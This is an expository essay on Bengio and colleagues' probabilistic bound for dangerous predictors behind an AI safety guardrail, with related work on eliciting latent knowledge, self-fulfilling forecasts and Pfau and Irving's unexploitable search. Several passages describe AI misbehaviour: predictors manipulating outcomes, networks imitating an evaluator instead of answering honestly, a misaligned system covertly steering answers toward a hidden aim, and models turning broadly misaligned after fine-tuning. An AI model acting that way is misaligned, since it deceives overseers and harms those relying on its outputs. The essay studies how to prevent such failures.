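To keep C_bad small, Bengio and colleagues rely on consequence-invariant training, which forbids developers from rewarding or selecting a predictor for the effects of its answers. This requirement applies to the loss, the weight-update rule and the choice of which saved version to keep. It rules out reinforcement learning from outcomes, and also some checks that look harmless. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on the bank, so a developer who compares two saved versions by the accuracy of their published forecasts might keep the one whose forecast caused the failure.

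Training may still teach the network to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. The target for these predictions is the posterior, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferred outcome. Developers would also have to avoid choosing between designs based on how events turned out, since that would select for consequences across training runs even if no single run did.

The formal version uses the same relabelling of future outcomes as the paper's definition of a predictor without preferences. If a relabelling turns predictor Q into Q* and predictor S into S*, an update must be exactly as likely to lead from Q* to S* as from Q to S. Bengio and colleagues call this a strong requirement that is difficult to test from behaviour. Gradient descent on a neural network probably can't meet it exactly. A relabelling might swap a future that takes three words to describe with one that takes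 thirty, and a network is unlikely to learn about both at the same speed.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, make the case without mathematics. They argue that a randomly initialized network has no coherent goals, that the training target has no preferences, and that the network receives no signal during training about which outcomes its answers led to. They add that getting accurate answers about the effects of hypothetical outputs remains an open problem. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, say that the design removes the predictor's incentives to manipulate people, conceal information or acquire influence, but they treat it as one layer of protection alongside independent checks, monitoring and limits on what the wider system can do.

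Removing an incentive doesn't rule out accidental enrichment, as the optimizer that changes only w1 shows. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and argue that such accidents should be small because nothing in training favours the dangerous predictors. Their argument is a reason to expect a modest C_bad, but it doesn't determine the value. The proof of the theorem doesn't use consequence-invariance. A sharper version of the theorem in an appendix lists it as a condition, but the proof of that version doesn't use it either.

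### The sharper bound

The appendix replaces the two worst-case numbers with a separate bound for each band. In simplified notation, the dangerous share of a band after t steps is at most

exp(K_train + K_init + ln N − dΨ),

where

- dΨ measures how rare any one dangerous pattern of errors is in the band, under a neutral distribution that treats predictors with the same loss roughly alike,
- d is the number of independent ways in which predictors in the band can differ,
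- N is the number of different patterns of errors that would cause the harm,
- K_init measures how much more common dangerous predictors are at random initialization than under the neutral distribution, and
- K_train measures how much training can raise their share by favouring features that affect its updates, such as the size of the gradient or the curvature of the loss.

Bengio and colleagues expect dΨ to be far larger than the other three terms together. Their simplest case, which they call isotropic, lets us check this. A predictor's errors form an arrow of fixed length in d dimensions, equally likely to point in any direction. Only m of the dimensions matter for the harm, and a predictor is dangerous if they account for at least a share v of the arrow's squared length. The average share is m/d, and for any larger v the chance of reaching it is at most e^(−E), with

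E = (d/2) × [v ln(v / (m/d)) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v) / (1 − m/d))].

If d = 1,000,000, m = 10,000 and v = 0.05, a dangerous predictor needs five times the average share. The bracket is then about 0.0413 and E is about 20,600, so the chance is below 10⁻⁸⁹⁰⁰.

The figure of 20,600 is only 2.06 × m, and Bengio and colleagues expect both ln N and K_train to be of the order of m. If each equaled m, the exponent would be about −600 and the bound would be tiny, but if each were 1.1 × m, the exponent would be positive and the bound would exceed 1, excluding nothing.

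A K_train of this size is plausible. If training makes each of m independent errors c times as likely, K_train is m × ln c. A factor of 8 per error is enough to cancel E, and the optimizer that changed only w1 produced a factor of 9.

Increasing d doesn't necessarily help. If d is a billion and v is still five times the average share, E is about 20,200. v stays at that multiple if the predictor's average error per query stays the same, because its total error then grows with d while the errors needed for the harm do not. Better accuracy helps because the harmful errors must then be larger relative to the ordinary ones. If v were a hundred times the average share, with d still at a billion, E would be about 1.8 million.

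K_train is also hard to determine. Bengio and colleagues define it by the most revealing value the features could take. If the features are detailed enough to identify the network, some value reveals with certainty that a network is dangerous, and the bound rises to at least 1. If the features are coarse, training may depend on something they leave out, which would violate an assumption of the proof. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is conservative and that what matters is how training reweights dangerous predictors on average. No one has estimated that average for a real network.

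### Ten thousand errors with one cause

To give a sense of scale, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Severe harm to 100 initially healthy users would require the predictor to pass 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If it wrongly passes each dangerous reply with probability 0.01, and these errors are independent, the probability that it passes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that the 0.01 is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

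Without independence, the dangerous share can be very different. Suppose one network in 100,000 has a single internal tendency to understate harm, strong enough to pass nearly every dangerous reply. The dangerous share is then near 10⁻⁵, however rarely the other networks pass dangerous replies. The error rate on any one reply, averaged over networks, would still be about 0.01, so measuring replies one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference.

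The tendency has to be very strong if the harm depends on every reply. A network that passed each one with a probability of 0.99 would pass all 10,000 only about twice in 10⁴⁴ attempts. But this kind of harm presumably doesn't require every reply, and the same network would almost certainly pass at least 9,800.

A network's errors are likely to have a common cause because the same weights produce all its answers. Bengio and colleagues take d to be roughly the number of queries, but a network with ten billion weights can vary in at most ten billion independent ways, and there are far more possible queries than that. Some models fine-tuned on insecure code began to misbehave on unrelated subjects, which is evidence that one learned change can coordinate answers across many topics.

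The common cause could be an ordinary mistake. A network might misread the definition of harm and count only injuries that put someone in hospital. Or it might fail to learn that releasing a reply has any effect. The guardrail compares the predicted risk if the reply goes out with the predicted risk if it doesn't, so a network that gives the same number both times will never trigger it.

Untrained networks are likely to have the second flaw. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting training with all answers near 0.5, since a harmful reply should pass only if the estimate of harm is unusually low. That reasoning holds for a guardrail that uses one estimate, but theirs uses the difference between two, which is zero for a network that answers 0.5 to everything. If the unfiltered chatbot would cause the harm, nearly all such networks are dangerous, R_shell is close to 1, and the simple product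 gives no useful bound. The sharper bound avoids this problem once training has left the high-loss bands, because it weights each band by how often runs are in it.

Bengio and colleagues reply to the worry about common causes in several ways. Errors spread over many answers tend to move a predictor into a band with higher loss. Training must give at least a minimum share of its weight to queries about harm. A misreading of harm would also tend to produce contradictions between paraphrases, or between a statement and its consequences, and the loss penalizes these. They argue that this holds whether the errors come from a goal inside the network or from poor approximation.

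These replies show that training works against such errors, but the penalty can be small when the harm is rare. Suppose releasing a reply raises the probability of harm from 0.0001 to 0.002, a rise of 3 in log-odds, and the network answers 0.0001 in both cases. This mistake raises its loss on that query by about 0.004 nats. If queries about harm carry 1% of the training weight and the network makes the same mistake on all of them, its overall loss rises by 0.00004 nats. The losses of Kim and colleagues' language models varied across seeds with a standard deviation 200 times as large. Even if the mistake moves the predictor to a higher band, the bound still has to hold in that band.

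### Errors that the loss hardly penalizes

The isotropic case treats every direction of error the same. In real networks, the loss rises steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, and predictors with the same loss can differ most along these flat directions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that if harmful errors lie along flat directions that fill much of the band, dangerous predictors could be much more common than the isotropic estimate implies.

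A modest amount of flatness is enough to reduce E to zero in the worked example. Suppose the loss penalizes squared errors in the 10,000 harmful directions a fifth as much as in the other 990,000. The typical squared error in each harmful direction is then five times as large, and the harmful directions account for 4.8% of the total. If the penalty falls to 19% of the usual one, they account for 5%, which was the threshold for danger. A typical predictor in the band is then about as likely as not to be dangerous, so E is zero.

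If the loss penalizes harmful errors more heavily than others, the isotropic estimate is too pessimistic, as Bengio and colleagues also point out. The outcome depends partly on how training samples its queries. If the specific queries that a harmful plan depends on are rare in training, the loss hardly penalizes errors on them, even if queries about harm as a group have a minimum weight.

### Loss bands that random networks never reach

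A randomly initialized network almost never has a low loss, so in the bands where training ends, R_shell is a ratio of two extremely small probabilities at initialization. Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimate for Pythia 31M illustrates how rarely a random draw would behave like even a small trained language model. If a band has a starting probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the dangerous share is 1% when its dangerous part has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰² and negligible when that part has 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, but nobody could tell these cases apart by drawing networks at random.

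Bengio and colleagues also assume that training never reaches a set of predictors that had zero probability at the start. This assumption could fail because some programs draw their starting weights from a limited range, and training can move weights outside it.

Choosing a different reference distribution could avoid both problems. The proof works for any distribution that gives each relevant band a positive probability. Researchers could therefore use a random walk among networks with low loss, count the dangerous ones it visits, and define C_bad relative to that. They would still have to show that ordinary training doesn't return dangerous predictors much more often than the walk does.

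### Trying to refute the bound

Bengio and colleagues propose a protocol for showing that a claimed value of R_shell is wrong:

1. Initialize many networks independently and record their losses.
2. Train many networks independently and record their losses too.
3. Search for dangerous predictors within narrow bands, by hand or with adversarial methods, especially in the bands where training tends to end.

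Bengio and colleagues say that finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but strictly it would show only that such predictors exist. A search can find a thousand dangerous networks in a band that contains 10¹⁰⁰ times as many safe ones. To estimate the share of dangerous networks, researchers have to sample the band without favouring them. Bengio and colleagues mention methods from statistical physics and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each training step so that a long run moves between solutions instead of settling on one.

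A bound on the product C_bad × R_shell is easier to refute than a bound on either number alone. Suppose a developer claims that the product is at most one in a billion. If one of 1,000 independent training runs returned a dangerous predictor, the claim would almost certainly be false, because the chance of such a result would be at most one in a million if the claim were true. If none of the runs returned one, that would show only that the rate of dangerous predictors is below 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Bengio and colleagues accept that experiments can refute a claim that R_shell is small but can't certify it without an argument about structure.

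Bengio and colleagues also suggest a test for K_train. Researchers would take networks with matched losses, label some as dangerous using a stand-in criterion, and check whether gradients, curvature or the state of the optimizer predict the label. If these features predict it well, K_train is large and training could easily favour dangerous networks by accident. Adding noise to training might reduce such accidents, but Bengio and colleagues haven't worked out its effect.

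All these tests need a way to recognise a dangerous predictor, but the definition refers to the true posterior, which nobody can calculate for a realistic problem. The regression tasks of Raventós and colleagues would be a good place to start because their exact Bayesian answers are known. Researchers could attach a simple guardrail to the network's answers, specify a harm that requires many wrong answers, and measure how often training produces a network that causes it. They could also check whether the errors occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

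### Freedom that remains near the optimum

The closest published challenge seems to be a theorem about honesty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026). Ward is also an author of the paper that contains the bound. In one example, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and every training label is right. A network can fit the labels by judging the code or by predicting what the engineer would say. The two rules disagree only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

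Friedl and colleagues prove that if training treats all optimal solutions alike, and the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data, training may return a network that imitates the evaluator instead of one that is honest. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every optimal network imitates them.

They say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. However, the theorem about perfect feedback shows that a bad outcome is possible without giving its probability, while Bengio and colleagues try to show that it is improbable. In addition, their predictor's training target is the posterior, not an engineer's labels. A predictor that gave the engineer's opinion instead of the posterior would have a positive loss wherever the two differ, so it would not be at the exact optimum. A predictor near the optimum can still give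 the engineer's opinion on queries with little training weight.

The bound doesn't cover choices made outside the network. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers a founder who asks for her startup's chance of success when investors will read the answer. Any of three answers, 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, would become correct once announced. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the software around the predictor chooses among them, while Heitzig wants a rule that removes the need to choose.

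Heitzig's rule reports the smallest set of probabilities that contains exactly those that could result from people acting on some part of the set or getting no answer. In a simple version for intervals, suppose the chance of success is 0.4 without any forecast, and repeatedly announcing the updated forecast would lower it to 0.1. The rule then reports 0.1 to 0.4, provided that announcing a range never causes a stronger reaction than the single values in it would. The rule leaves the predictor no discretion, but its answer can still influence the outcome, since a founder who hears "0.1 to 0.4" may well lose heart. He also offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value, which in this example would report 0.1 to 0.9.

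Pfau and Irving (2025) use randomness to deal with the same kind of freedom in *Unexploitable search*. They consider tasks with many equally good solutions, such as giving research advice, where a misaligned system could score well every time and still choose solutions that serve another aim. If each of 1,000 questions has ten equally good answers, and one of the ten helps a certain company, the system can choose that answer every time. A system that chose at random would choose it only about 100 times.

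They propose a game between two players to enforce this randomness. Bob secretly picks a rule that flags some outputs as evil, and Alice then produces an output. Alice wins if the rule doesn't flag it. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a similar output that scores as well and isn't flagged. Because Alice doesn't know the rule, Bob can exploit any regular preference she has for one kind of solution. With unlimited computation and a reward of either 0 or 1, her best strategy is to choose uniformly among the high-scoring outputs.

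Pfau and Irving conclude that this is safe on the assumption that every bad output has a good one nearby with a similar score. At least half of Alice's outputs are then good, which they describe as a weak goal. Rewarding variety alone would achieve the same result at the exact optimum, but a system that falls short of it could add variety in harmless details, such as a program's variable names. They therefore suggest limiting Bob to rules that a short prompt can express, so that the game focuses on differences that matter.

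A commenter objects that Bob could also flag good outputs, which would push a well-behaved Alice into producing bad ones half the time. The reply is that most of Bob's rules would have nothing to do with safety, and that a misaligned Alice would struggle to serve the same hidden aim across many questions. The commenter would prefer to penalize outputs that differ from what a human would have written, but that requires human examples and could limit the system to human ability.

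In proposing the bound, Bengio and colleagues argue that coordinated errors are unlikely to arise, while Pfau and Irving use their game to try to break up any coordination that exists. Developers of a guardrail could apply Pfau and Irving's idea by training five predictors separately and choosing one at random to check each reply. If one of the five passed all 10,000 dangerous replies to the chatbot's users and the other four blocked them, about 2,000 would still get through. That would prevent the harm only if causing it took more replies than got through, and the method fails if all five predictors have learned the same mistake.
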